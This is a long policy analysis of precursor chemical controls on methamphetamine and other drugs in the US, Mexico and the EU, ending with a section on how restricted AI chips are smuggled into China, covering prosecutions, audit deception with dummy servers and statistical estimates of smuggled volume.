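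The burden on doctors seems to have been small. Medical associations in both states told GAO that their members had noticed little change, and the state Medicaid programmes already required a prescription to pay for the medicine. CHPA, the manufacturers' trade association, opposed the rule, but even a 2011 study it commissioned found that visits to doctors in Oregon had not grown significantly, because patients could ask for a prescription by telephone or fax.

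Later industry-funded work by the economist Alex Brill gave a more pessimistic estimate, putting the extra cost to patients, insurers and government at $59 million, but Freeman and colleagues found little evidence of how he had calculated it. CHPA spent an average of about $1.4 million a year on lobbying between 2010 and 2015. Over roughly the same period, legislators in 27 states introduced more than 100 prescription bills, but no state joined Oregon and Mississippi in requiring prescriptions.

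Few patients complained to the pharmacy boards, but this is only weak evidence that they didn't mind, since nobody had surveyed patients in either state about the rule. In Kentucky, surveys asked health professionals about a proposed prescription rule. Of 431 pharmacists, 56 per cent supported it. Of 243 physicians, 41 per cent were in favour and 40 per cent against.

Whether the rule was worth its cost depends on how many laboratories it prevented. Tennessee spent about $70.1 million on foster care for children it removed from laboratory homes between 2007 and 2011, or roughly $9,500 for each reported incident. At that rate, the 639 fewer incidents in Mississippi in 2011 than in 2009 would have saved about $6 million, or about $35 for each of the roughly 170,000 extra prescriptions filled in 2011. But if Mississippi's count would have fallen as far as Louisiana's anyway, the rule prevented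 only 91 incidents and saved about $5 per prescription.

Neither figure includes burns, clean-up or police time, all of which would strengthen the case for the rule, or the harm to patients who went without treatment, which would weaken it.

### A tighter limit in the log

States could also reduce sales without requiring prescriptions, by limiting how much each person could buy in a year. Kentucky set a limit of 24 grams from July 2012. An organiser who wanted 900 grams a month would need 450 buyers under that limit, compared with 100 under the federal cap. Kentucky's incidents fell by 52 per cent between 2012 and 2013, compared with 10 per cent nationally. Tennessee set a limit of 28.8 grams in 2014, and its incidents fell by 43 per cent that year, compared with 23 per cent nationally. Indiana set a looser limit of 61.2 grams in 2013, and its incidents rose by 6 per cent that year.

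Since 2011, Arkansas has required pharmacists to judge whether a customer has a legitimate medical need before selling pseudoephedrine without a prescription. Sales fell from 975,060 transactions in 2009 to 120,435 in 2014, and incidents fell from 671 to 43.

These comparisons are cruder than the studies of Mississippi, and Kentucky's count had begun to fall before its yearly limit could have had its full effect. But they fit a 2012 study in *JAMA* by Talbert and colleagues, in which each additional 13 grams of pseudoephedrine sold per 100 residents of a Kentucky county in 2010 was associated with one more laboratory there. The study could not show which caused the other, because laboratories also create demand for the tablets.

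Freeman and colleagues concluded that any policy that greatly reduces non-prescription sales is likely to reduce small laboratories, and they preferred strict yearly limits or pharmacists' judgement to a prescription rule. Their review suggests that GAO was partly comparing a strict control with a loose one. The federal cap works out to about 110 grams a year, more than four times Kentucky's limit. Laboratories kept spreading under a log with that cap, but this does not show that a log with a tighter limit would fail too.

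### Both states return to the counter

Mississippi and Oregon repealed their prescription rules in 2021, effective 1 January 2022. Mississippi's Senate voted 42–4 for repeal and its House 117–3 (Corder, 2021, *MS Legislature loosens access to pseudoephedrine*). Oregon's House voted 54–4 for repeal, and the Portland Tribune reported a 27–2 vote in the state's Senate.

Senator Joey Fillingane, the main author of Mississippi's bill, said that drug agents were seeing more methamphetamine smuggled from abroad (Associated Press, 2021). Some consumers had also complained that the decongestants they could buy without a prescription were too weak. *HB 2648 Staff Measure Summary* (Droppers, 2021) records that Oregon legislators discussed how common pseudoephedrine was in allergy medicines and how other states used NPLEx.

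The repeals were not an admission that the rule had failed. The Oregon bill's floor manager, Representative Bill Post, said that the rule had worked and that laboratories "went way down to almost nothing", according to Hermiston Herald's *Bill erasing requirement for pseudoephedrine prescription passes House* (2021).

Oregon and Mississippi both replaced the prescription requirement with an electronic log. Oregon adopted the federal limits, according to the Consumer Healthcare Products Association (2021), which called the repeal a major victory for consumers. Mississippi Code's *Sale or distribution of products containing limited quantities of pseudoephedrine or ephedrine* (2025) sets a lower limit of 7.2 grams in 30 days and gives police real-time access to the log. Oregon police need a subpoena to see theirs. Mississippi's whole pharmacy act, including this rule, will expire on 1 July 2029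 unless legislators renew it, according to the Mississippi Legislature's *Report of Conference Committee*.

The repeals offer a second test of the prescription rule. A large and lasting return of small laboratories after 2022 would be strong evidence that the rule had been suppressing them. If the counts stayed low, the result would be harder to interpret, because the new logs might be working or imported methamphetamine might have left users with little reason to make their own. Small changes would be almost no evidence either way, because Oregon had only seven incidents in 2014 and Mississippi two, so a single police operation could double either count.

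## Switching to other ingredients and other suppliers

Mississippi's prescription rule made one ingredient harder to get, but users could still buy methamphetamine smuggled from abroad. Drug makers can replace a controlled ingredient with another chemical, much as a company that cannot buy restricted chips might rent computing power. Production can also move to a country where the ingredient is easier to get, or a producer can buy the same ingredient from a different supplier.

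Listing more chemicals helps only when producers switch ingredients. Regulators need help from another government if producers switch countries, and better checks on sellers if they switch suppliers.

### The shock of 1995

In mid-1995 the US government acted against suppliers that were diverting precursors to methamphetamine makers. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured the effects on the drug market, users' health and crime. They used an interrupted time series, which compares figures from before and after a sudden event and looks for a change that the earlier trend cannot explain.

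| Measure | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price of methamphetamine | Tripled | Original level within 4 months |
| Purity | From 90% to 20% | Near the earlier level within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | −50% | Near the earlier level within 18 months |
| Treatment admissions | −35% | Near the earlier level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | −50% | Near the earlier level within 18 months |

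Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell by 55 per cent, but property and violent crime did not fall substantially. Other drugs provide a check on these results, since a general change in policing or hospital practice should have affected them too. *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, a systematic review by Giommoni, Jepsen and Murray, reports that hospital admissions in California for marijuana, heroin and cocaine did not change.

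The price recovered much sooner than the purity. If that price was for a gram as sold, buyers were soon paying the old price for a weaker drug, since a gram at 20 per cent purity contains less than a quarter as much methamphetamine as one at 90 per cent. The four-month figure would then understate how long the shock lasted.

It is less clear which government action caused the shock. A federal law tightening controls on ephedrine tablets took effect at almost the same time, in August 1995. Other researchers credited that law with cutting hospital admissions in California by 48 per cent, arrests by 51 per cent and purity by 68 percentage points. Dobkin and Nicosia's figures are 50 per cent, 50 per cent and 70 points. The two sets of figures almost certainly measure the same event, but the review counts them as two successful interventions.

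A shock this large may also be a poor guide to the effects of ordinary enforcement. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) point out in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* that a modest drop in supply might mainly affect the least addicted users. If those users seldom end up in hospital, a shock one-tenth the size would bring less than a tenth of the benefit.

### One exemption after another

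Congress passed several laws, including the 1995 one, to keep ephedrine and pseudoephedrine from illegal drug makers, but each left something out. A 1988 law covered bulk powder but not tablets. In April 1994, the DEA began requiring records of ephedrine tablet sales. Laboratories soon changed precursors, according to the DEA notice *Combination Ephedrine and Pseudoephedrine Drug Products Are Being Seized*, and police were finding pseudoephedrine products and products that combined ephedrine with other medicines.

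A 1996 law covered those products but exempted blister packs, and a 2000 law lowered the purchase limits but kept the exemption. Dobkin and colleagues write that each of these federal laws led producers to switch to unregulated sources. By 2004 many American laboratories relied on ordinary cold medicine, and states began to put it behind the counter.

Methamphetamine producers could keep using the same chemical because successive laws exempted some forms of it. Congress could have covered powder, tablets and blister packs from the start, but people buying cold medicine would then have faced the restrictions more than a decade earlier.

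### Mexico's restrictions

As American controls tightened, more of the production for American users moved to Mexico, which then introduced its own restrictions. The table shows the main ones and their effects. The effects come from *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni, 2024), which reviews 12 studies by James Cunningham's research team. A dash means the team found little or no effect.

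| Date | Measure | Treatment admissions, Texas | Treatment admissions, Mexico | Samples of the potent form in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2005 | Pseudoephedrine imports limited to lawful needs | −11% | −12% | −40.5% |
| March 2007 | Closure of a chemical company | −48% | −56% | −26.6% |
| September 2007 | Prescription requirement | – | – | – |
| July 2008 | Ban on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, with few exceptions | – | −15% | – |

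The last column shows how producers responded. Methamphetamine has two mirror-image forms, one much more potent than the other. The drug consists mainly of the potent form when made from pseudoephedrine, but contains more of the weaker form when made from P-2-P, a chemical that perfume makers use. Laboratory analysis can therefore show that producers have changed ingredients. *Mexico's precursor chemical controls*, by Cunningham, Maxwell and colleagues, reports that less potent types of methamphetamine appeared in the United States after Mexico restricted precursors.

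Closing one company had a larger effect on treatment admissions than banning pseudoephedrine. The authorities accused the company of illegally importing more than 60 tons of the chemical, and seized over $200 million in cash. The ban came 16 months after the closure, when many producers had probably already lost their pseudoephedrine or stopped relying on it. In *Essential/precursor chemicals and drug consumption*, Cunningham, Liu and Callaghan (2016) estimated that the closure also reduced the number of Americans who had used methamphetamine in the past year by 35 per cent, and the number who had used it in the past month by 45 per cent.

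Giommoni warns that the team's studies sometimes assumed too readily when a measure would take effect, and neglected other explanations for sudden changes in the market. But the U.S. Department of Justice also reported that Mexican production fell in 2007 and early 2008 because of the restrictions, and that U.S. supply depended directly on that production.

The fall did not last. By 2010 most methamphetamine available in the United States was made from P-2-P, according to *The influence of transformations in supply on methamphetamine initiation*. Mexican manufacturers used it to produce a purer drug on a larger scale. The number of methamphetamine samples that American police seized rose by 75 per cent between 2014 and 2019. The pseudoephedrine controls had led producers to largely abandon that ingredient, but had not prevented a larger industry from growing up around P-2-P.

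### Where the supply comes from now

By 2016, Mexican organisations made about 90 per cent of the methamphetamine used in the United States, and about 80 per cent of the precursors they used came from China, according to USCC (2016), a commission that advises Congress on China. More recent evidence does not suggest that production has returned to the United States. NSDPI's *Precursors, Ports, and Pills* (2026), from a University of Virginia institute, found that the drug laboratories discovered in Mexico were overwhelmingly in areas where the Sinaloa and Jalisco cartels operate. Most were methamphetamine laboratories, which the institute links partly to demand inside Mexico, so the number of laboratories does not measure exports.

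American controls caused part of this shift. In a 2023 study summarised by Giommoni and colleagues, Freylejer and Orr estimated that state restrictions on cold medicine raised the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States by 114 to 190 per cent. The market share of imports then rose from about 60 per cent to between 75 and 85 per cent near the Mexican border, and from 40 per cent to between 60 and 75 per cent in the areas farthest from it.

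The study also estimated that these imports reduced the controls' effect on methamphetamine prices by 62 to 83 per cent. Prices still rose by 30 to 35 per cent near the border and by 40 to 55 per cent farther away.

Dobkin and colleagues estimated that American production fell by about 25 per cent under the same laws, but found no evidence that the price rose once they adjusted for quality. The researchers therefore agree that imports replaced much of the lost production, but disagree on whether users paid more.

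Controls can also change who runs the trade. In *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, Petruželka and Barták examined Czech restrictions on cold medicine in a market of mostly small producers. Rates of arrests and non-fatal poisonings changed little, but organised crime groups and foreign nationals became more involved. New Canadian rules in 2003 coincided with a puzzling increase in the purity of methamphetamine in the United States. Cunningham's colleagues suggested a similar explanation, that sophisticated producers may have taken customers from small ones that could no longer get supplies.

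### Chemicals made to stay off the lists

Producers who switched to P-2-P still needed a controlled chemical. Designer precursors let them avoid the controls. Midgette and Reuter (2024) cite the wide range of substitute ingredients as one reason synthetic drugs are harder to police than plant-based drugs.

Designer precursors appeared in Europe around 2010. The European Commission traces how traffickers moved from one substitute for P-2-P to the next. After the EU listed one substitute, APAAN, in late 2013, seizures of it dropped. By 2018 traffickers were using a related chemical, APAA. They expected the EU to list that too, so they moved on to MAPA. The EU listed both in 2020, and seizures of both declined, but traffickers already had further replacements. The EU listed two of these, EAPA and DEPAPD, in 2022 and 2023.

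The next table gives total EU seizures of key precursors, the chemicals that contain the core of the finished drug. It covers precursors of ecstasy and other synthetic drugs as well as methamphetamine and amphetamine.

| Year | Designer precursors (tonnes) | Traditional precursors (tonnes) | Newly listed substitutes for P-2-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 53.4 | 37.3 | APAAN |
| 2014 | 11.7 | 3.4 | |
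| 2015 | 7.2 | 8.9 | |
| 2018 | 70.3 | 10.7 | |
| 2020 | 36.1 | 6.5 | APAA and MAPA |
| 2021 | 16.6 | 7.3 | |
| 2022 | 40.8 | 6.8 | EAPA |
| 2023 | 131.1 | 14.2 | DEPAPD |

Seizures of designer precursors fell by 86 per cent in the two years after the EU listed APAAN. But seizures of traditional precursors fell by 91 per cent in the first of those years, so the listing cannot be the whole explanation. The drop after the 2020 listings is better evidence of an effect, because seizures of designer precursors more than halved while those of traditional precursors rose slightly.

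Neither drop lasted. Seizures of designer precursors took five years to exceed their 2013 level, but only two to exceed their 2020 level. Two episodes are too few to establish a trend, and seizures depend on how hard police look. Still, designer precursors made up about 90 per cent of the key precursors seized in 2023, so listing chemicals one at a time has not stopped the trade.

### Faster lists or wider ones

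Traffickers can find a replacement for a chemical faster than the European Union can list it. The European Commission says that listing can easily take a year, because officials must consult the public, notify trading partners and give the European Parliament and the Council two months to object.

A simple model shows what regulators could gain from speeding up. Suppose officials take *l* months to list each new chemical, and producers start looking for a replacement only when the listing takes effect. If they need *r* months to find one, the share of time in which they have no unlisted ingredient is

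r ÷ (r + l).

As an invented example, suppose officials take 12 months to list each new chemical and producers then take 3 months to replace it. Producers are short of ingredients for 3 months in every 15, or 20 per cent of the time. Halving the listing time raises this to 33 per cent. If officials instead list a whole family of related chemicals, and producers then need 12 months to find something outside it, they are short half the time. This model makes controls look more effective than they are, because producers who prepare a replacement in advance, as they did with MAPA, are never short. Listing a wider family may cover a replacement that producers have already prepared, which faster listing does little to address.

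The UN has moved towards wider lists. INCB's *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025) shows that the Commission on Narcotic Drugs added ten precursors between 2014 and 2023, then 18 in a single vote in March 2024. Sixteen of the 18 were designer precursors from two groups of closely related chemicals, one connected with P-2-P and the other with an ecstasy precursor. Police had never found most of these 16. The 1988 convention requires evidence that drug makers use a chemical before the commission can list it, so a strict reading would have kept them off the list, but every member of the commission voted in favour.

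The UN tables still list each chemical in the two groups by name, and adding a related chemical would require another vote. Some national laws also cover families or derivatives of controlled precursors. The European Commission cites the United States, Canada, Argentina, Mexico and, since September 2024, China as examples.

For chemicals that no treaty covers, the INCB keeps a **limited international special surveillance list**. It includes substitutes that drug makers are known to use, descriptions of groups of related chemicals, and recommended steps for governments and companies. Recent additions include precursors of nitazenes, a class of synthetic opioids. The INCB can change the list quickly because it is not binding, but sellers may ignore it for the same reason.

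The EU has a similar voluntary list, but national authorities share it only with companies they trust. This keeps it from traffickers, but also from many honest sellers of unlisted chemicals, who may not know which orders are suspicious. EU law also allows member states to act against suspicious trade in unlisted chemicals, but only a few have passed the necessary rules, and officials have found it hard to gather enough evidence to intervene.

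The impact assessment for the Commission's December 2025 proposal calls listing chemicals one by one too slow and too narrow for designer precursors, and describes listing whole families of chemicals as a way to get ahead of traffickers.

Wider lists could make lawful research harder. Six companies told the Commission's researchers that the growth of designer precursors had already hindered research by restricting access to some substances. An exemption for small research quantities would address much of the problem, since a few grams are of little use to a commercial drug maker.

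Customs officers may also fail to recognise a chemical that a family rule covers. Many designer precursors have no registry number or customs code of their own. Handheld devices can compare a sample's spectrum with a library of known substances, but the library may not include a new chemical. A family rule lets officials act once a laboratory has identified the chemical, but someone must first suspect the shipment and send a sample.

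### China's export permits

A government can also make it harder to change suppliers. In November 2025, China began requiring permits for fentanyl precursors bound for North America, and in May 2026 it extended the requirement to more chemicals. The permits could have a large effect because so many of the region's drug ingredients come from China.

The Chinese rules do not stop a trader from shipping through a third country or a drug maker from turning to a supplier elsewhere. The accusations in the Gujarat forgery case suggest that Mexican cartels may already have suppliers in India. The Chinese rules are also too recent for the kind of before-and-after study researchers did of the 1995 shock. A fall in direct shipments from China would be encouraging, but it would not show that less fentanyl was reaching users unless shipments through other countries stayed flat.

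### New entries for nerve agents

Chemical weapons raise a similar problem. In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the CWC's Schedules did not name at the time. In November 2019 the treaty's members agreed to add Novichoks and some toxic carbamates to Schedule 1, mostly as families of chemicals. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

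The delay in listing mattered less than it would have for a drug precursor, because the general-purpose criterion already made the Salisbury agent a chemical weapon. Adding these agents to the schedules extended routine declarations and inspections to them. By contrast, EU drug precursor law places no binding duties on companies that sell unlisted chemicals, so a seller may have nothing to report until officials list a designer precursor.

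Drug law could follow the weapons treaty and ban the supply of any chemical, listed or not, for illegal drug making. Prosecutors would then have to prove what the seller knew, which is easier for a chemical with no known lawful use than for one that perfume makers buy by the tonne. Customs officers would still need lists to decide which of thousands of shipments to open.

### Displacement or delay

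Sceptics can argue that precursor controls only move production around. The methamphetamine market recovered from the 1995 supply shock within 18 months, Mexican producers replaced pseudoephedrine with P-2-P, and European traffickers replaced one designer precursor with the next. In discussing Mexico's recent reforms, NSDPI says that controls can suppress the flow of chemicals but the risk of displacement remains high.

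Even a temporary shortage can prevent a lot of harm. If hospital admissions fell by half in 1995 and then rose steadily to their old level over 18 months, the shortage prevented four and a half months' worth of admissions at the earlier rate. The benefit was probably larger, because methamphetamine use had been growing and admissions would likely have kept rising without the shortage.

Governments can also shock the market more than once. Cunningham's team associated the federal wholesale controls of 1989, 1995 and 1997 with falls in California hospital admissions of 35, 48 and 53 per cent. The market at least partly recovered each time, but later controls still had an effect. Repeating a shock the size of the 1995 one every three years would prevent about one admission in eight.

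Some effects have lasted longer. After the United States began regulating potassium permanganate in 1989, American production and exports of sodium permanganate, a direct substitute in making cocaine, eventually surged. In December 2006 the government regulated sodium permanganate too. Cunningham's team found that the price of cocaine then doubled and the number of past-year users fell by 32 per cent, with little or no recovery over the next several years.

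This is the best evidence that closing off a substitute can work, but the rule took effect only three months before Mexico closed the pseudoephedrine company, and the same team found large, lasting falls in methamphetamine use after the closure. Something else that disrupted Mexican traffickers in those months could have contributed to both declines. The numbers of heroin and marijuana users did not change, which makes a general disruption less likely but doesn't rule it out.

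The controls that worked best tended to affect large suppliers. In their review, Giommoni and colleagues judged 14 of 37 interventions effective: five of the ten aimed at wholesale trade, seven of the 25 aimed at retail sales, and both closures of companies that diverted chemicals. These counts are rough because they include the two overlapping interventions of 1995, and because a fall in the number of laboratories counts as a success even if drug use stayed the same. They found that the ineffective measures targeted chemicals that drug makers weren't using, focused on small producers, or failed because suppliers found new sources or routes.

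Pseudoephedrine was a promising target because making it requires a complex, large-scale industrial process, which leaves governments relatively few factories to watch. Designer precursors have much weaker links to legitimate industry, so fewer honest companies are in a position to report suspicious orders.

The evidence therefore supports using controls to disrupt a drug's supply temporarily, especially when a few suppliers provide most of an ingredient and the alternatives are worse or take time to develop. It gives little reason to expect one restriction to shrink the supply permanently. Whether a temporary disruption is worthwhile depends on how much harm it prevents and how much the controls burden lawful buyers. The case is strong for the 1995 action, which fell mainly on companies supplying drug makers, even though the market recovered. It is weaker for retail limits that inconvenience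 millions of people with colds while imports replace most of the lost methamphetamine.

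## How restricted AI chips reach barred buyers

Chinese companies had no equal substitute for the most powerful American AI chips, whereas a drug maker who loses one ingredient can often switch to another. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Grunewald and Aird (2023) expected Chinese-made chips to lag well behind for a decade. A company that cannot buy the American chips legally therefore has a strong reason to get them through an intermediary. Once the chips are in China, dealers can resell them openly because doing so breaks no Chinese law.

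### From designer to data centre

Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains in Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*, why chips are hard to follow. American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories outside the United States make them, so American officials have fewer chances to notice a diversion. A chip may then pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the end user.

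Any of these sales can obscure who the end user is. A chip designer that sells to a server maker may rely on that company to identify the final customer. The server maker sees a purchase order and supporting documents, which the buyer can falsify. A distributor that ships a few machines to each of many small companies has little reason to investigate any one of them, and a reseller may buy stock before it has a customer. Even after a data centre receives its servers, it can repack them and send them on.

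Barred buyers can also rent the chips' computing power over the internet, while the servers stay in the data centre. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, reports in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that US rules generally allowed Chinese customers to rent chips located outside China, subject to limits on their use and checks against sanctions lists. The smuggling estimates below exclude these rentals.

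### The forecast of 2023

Grunewald and Aird described two ways to exploit this chain on a large scale. In the first, smugglers set up many shell companies in several countries, each of which places small orders with distributors. This is split purchasing with companies instead of recruited shoppers. In the second, a few cloud companies serve some real customers as cover, order in bulk from Nvidia or a server maker, and ship a large fraction of the machines to China. Each company can move far more chips this way, but sellers vet bulk buyers more strictly.

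The two researchers forecast what would happen in 2025 if smugglers aimed for large quantities and governments took no new countermeasures. The last column shows how much less computing power per dollar smugglers would get than ordinary buyers.

| | Chips smuggled in 2025 | 95% range | Computing power lost per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small buyers | 1,500 | 10 to 190,000 | 20% |
| A few large fronts | 14,000 | 900 to 210,000 | 3% |
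| Overall forecast | 5,500 | 150 to 200,000 | |

The overall figure is lower than the one for large fronts partly because they suspected that smuggling on this scale was harder than it looked from a distance. They put the chance that smugglers would obtain more than 25,000 chips at about 20 per cent.

Epoch AI now estimates that smugglers moved 280,000 chips in 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 110,000 to 751,000. If that is right, the central forecast was about 50 times too low, and the actual number was probably above the top of the forecast's range. However, the US government tightened its chip controls in the same month the forecast appeared. In April 2025 it also began to require licences for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China, and this made smuggled chips more attractive.

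Grunewald and Aird's forecast also underestimated the cost to buyers, because it assumed that smugglers would only break even. Epoch AI suggests that smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which gives the buyer a third to a half less computing power for each dollar. A markup of 50 per cent on $2.5 billion worth of servers would bring in an extra $1.25 billion, which could fund warehouses and false paperwork.

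### The server case of March 2026

In the largest known prosecution, one customer allegedly spent $2.5 billion. Prosecutors in Manhattan filed the indictment on 17 March 2026 and made it public two days later, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). They charged a co-founder of an American server maker, the general manager of its Taiwan office and an outside broker. Fortune (2026) identifies the server maker as Supermicro and notes that the company itself has not been accused.

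According to the indictment summary in the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants had executives of a South-East Asian firm, "Company-1", order servers as if for the firm's own use. The server maker assembled many of the machines in the United States, shipped them to its site in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for the journey to China. Prosecutors say false records persuaded the server maker's staff that Company-1 was the end user.

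Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, but that is not the amount smuggled. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The indictment, as quoted by Epoch AI, also alleges that most of the servers Company-1 ordered for the defendants ended up in China.

To satisfy the server maker's compliance team, the defendants allegedly set out thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of machines already in China. Some stood in a rented warehouse for an audit in August 2025. The broker and an associate later prepared some of the same replicas for a US Commerce Department inspection, and surveillance cameras filmed the pair using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers.

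The auditors could have expected something like this. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee cites a December 2024 news investigation that found smugglers copying the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China. Counting boxes and reading stickers would not expose this, but switching on a few randomly chosen machines probably would.

The server maker needed to find out whether Company-1 could use the machines it was buying. Prosecutors allege that Company-1 could neither use nor store so many. Adding up its purchases would not have helped, because the server maker already knew how much it had sold to Company-1. The know-your-customer checks also had a weakness that Taminco's did not, because two of the people accused of deceiving the compliance team were senior colleagues.

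These are allegations, and the defendants are presumed innocent. The most serious charge, conspiring to violate export-control law, carries up to 20 years in prison.

In a case with some of the same features, prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people in August 2026, reportedly including an Nvidia senior manager and two Supermicro employees (Slashdot, *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China*, 2026). Mills (2026), in *AI Chip Smuggling Nets Nvidia Manager in Taiwan*, writes that the group allegedly exported 74 servers to China and staged a fake data-centre audit, and that officials seized another 56 at the border. Breaking US export controls is not itself a crime in Taiwan, so prosecutors had to use other charges, such as breach of trust. Prosecutors face a similar problem in countries that have joined the CWC but not passed laws to enforce it.

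### Buying a few hundred at a time

Small purchases have also led to charges. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced conspiracy charges in a Florida case against two US citizens and two Chinese nationals, all living in the United States. Epoch AI lists it as the Janford Realtor case and puts the quantity at 400 Nvidia A100s, which together have about as much computing power as 126 H100s, the model that followed.

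Four hundred chips is a small lot, but a small lot is not necessarily a split purchase. Epoch lists 12 alleged smuggling cases and describes none of them as a network of shell companies placing small orders. The two smallest involve a merchant in Shenzhen with 60 chips and a college student with six.

Many of the other cases are medium-sized. One broker arranged a $120 million order, about 2,400 chips, for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order's size triggered a compulsory visit from Nvidia staff, but they came to check that the equipment was properly installed. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a California company owner in a larger case. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an alleged plan to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company and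 ship them to China through Thailand.

Few of these accusations have been tested in court. The notes to Epoch's list mention only one plea deal, in the case of a company called Hao Global. That case covers 1,776 H100s, less than 1 per cent of the computing power in the list. In a joint statement of 16 November, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, but did not give the number of convictions.

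### The Megaspeed inquiry

The second-largest case in Epoch AI's list involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to reporting quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023. Nvidia's own inventory of Megaspeed's sites found servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips, or about 50,000 fewer. No charges against the company have been reported.

Like the missing tonne at the resin factory, this gap does not prove diversion. The chips might be in China, in storage, or at a site that Nvidia did not count. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none were smuggled.

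The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List, its trade blacklist (Revell, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, 2026). The company now needs a licence to receive US exports and is unlikely to get one. The department also listed six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The rule's stated reason is a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026), a much lower standard than proof that they diverted anything.

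Singapore's prime minister said the next day that his government was still investigating whether Megaspeed had broken Singaporean law. Investigators had questioned the former chief executive but found no basis for prosecution, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Malaysia is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary sent imported hardware abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

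Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A credible census could establish where the 50,000 chips are, if the counters check more than labels.

### Estimating the chips nobody saw

Researchers cannot tell from known cases how much smuggling goes undetected, so they have built statistical models. Most of these models measure computing power in **H100-equivalents**. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that a chip's value in this unit is its peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by that of an H100, so a newer chip can count as more than one.

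Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. That would be about a third of China's total computing power. The range comes from two calculations, each repeated many times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

The first starts with the chips that left the legal supply chain. Alleged diversions in court cases and news reports add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch discounts this total for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that may not have reached China, then scales it up for smuggling that nobody detected:

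total smuggled = alleged diversions × share that is real ÷ share detected.

Most of the uncertainty in Epoch's estimate comes from the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that investigators and journalists have detected. Epoch uses a median of about 25 per cent, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which are only loose comparisons. It gives the range as 10 to 80 per cent in the main text but 10 to 60 per cent in a note. If 150,000 H100-equivalents remain after the discounts, the true total would be 600,000 at a detection rate of 25 per cent, 1.5 million at 10 per cent, and under 190,000 at 80 per cent.

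The second calculation starts with the market inside China. It multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. For 2024, Epoch assumes that there were between 38 and 150 dealers and that most of them sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The median result for the whole period is 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the first calculation.

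The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made a similar estimate for 2024 in *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), and ChinaTalk extended that estimate through 2025. The table gives Epoch's summary of all three estimates, with 90 per cent ranges.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
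| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1,593,000) |

Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025 without naming its source. The estimate matches Epoch's count of 466,000 chips. ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 is numerically closer, but it measures H100-equivalents rather than chips.

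The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS method, and Grunewald co-wrote both the 2023 forecast and the CNAS paper. The data on dealers are also limited. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese websites, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but warned that the figures were probably unreliable. Several dealers could advertise the same chips, or chips they did not have.

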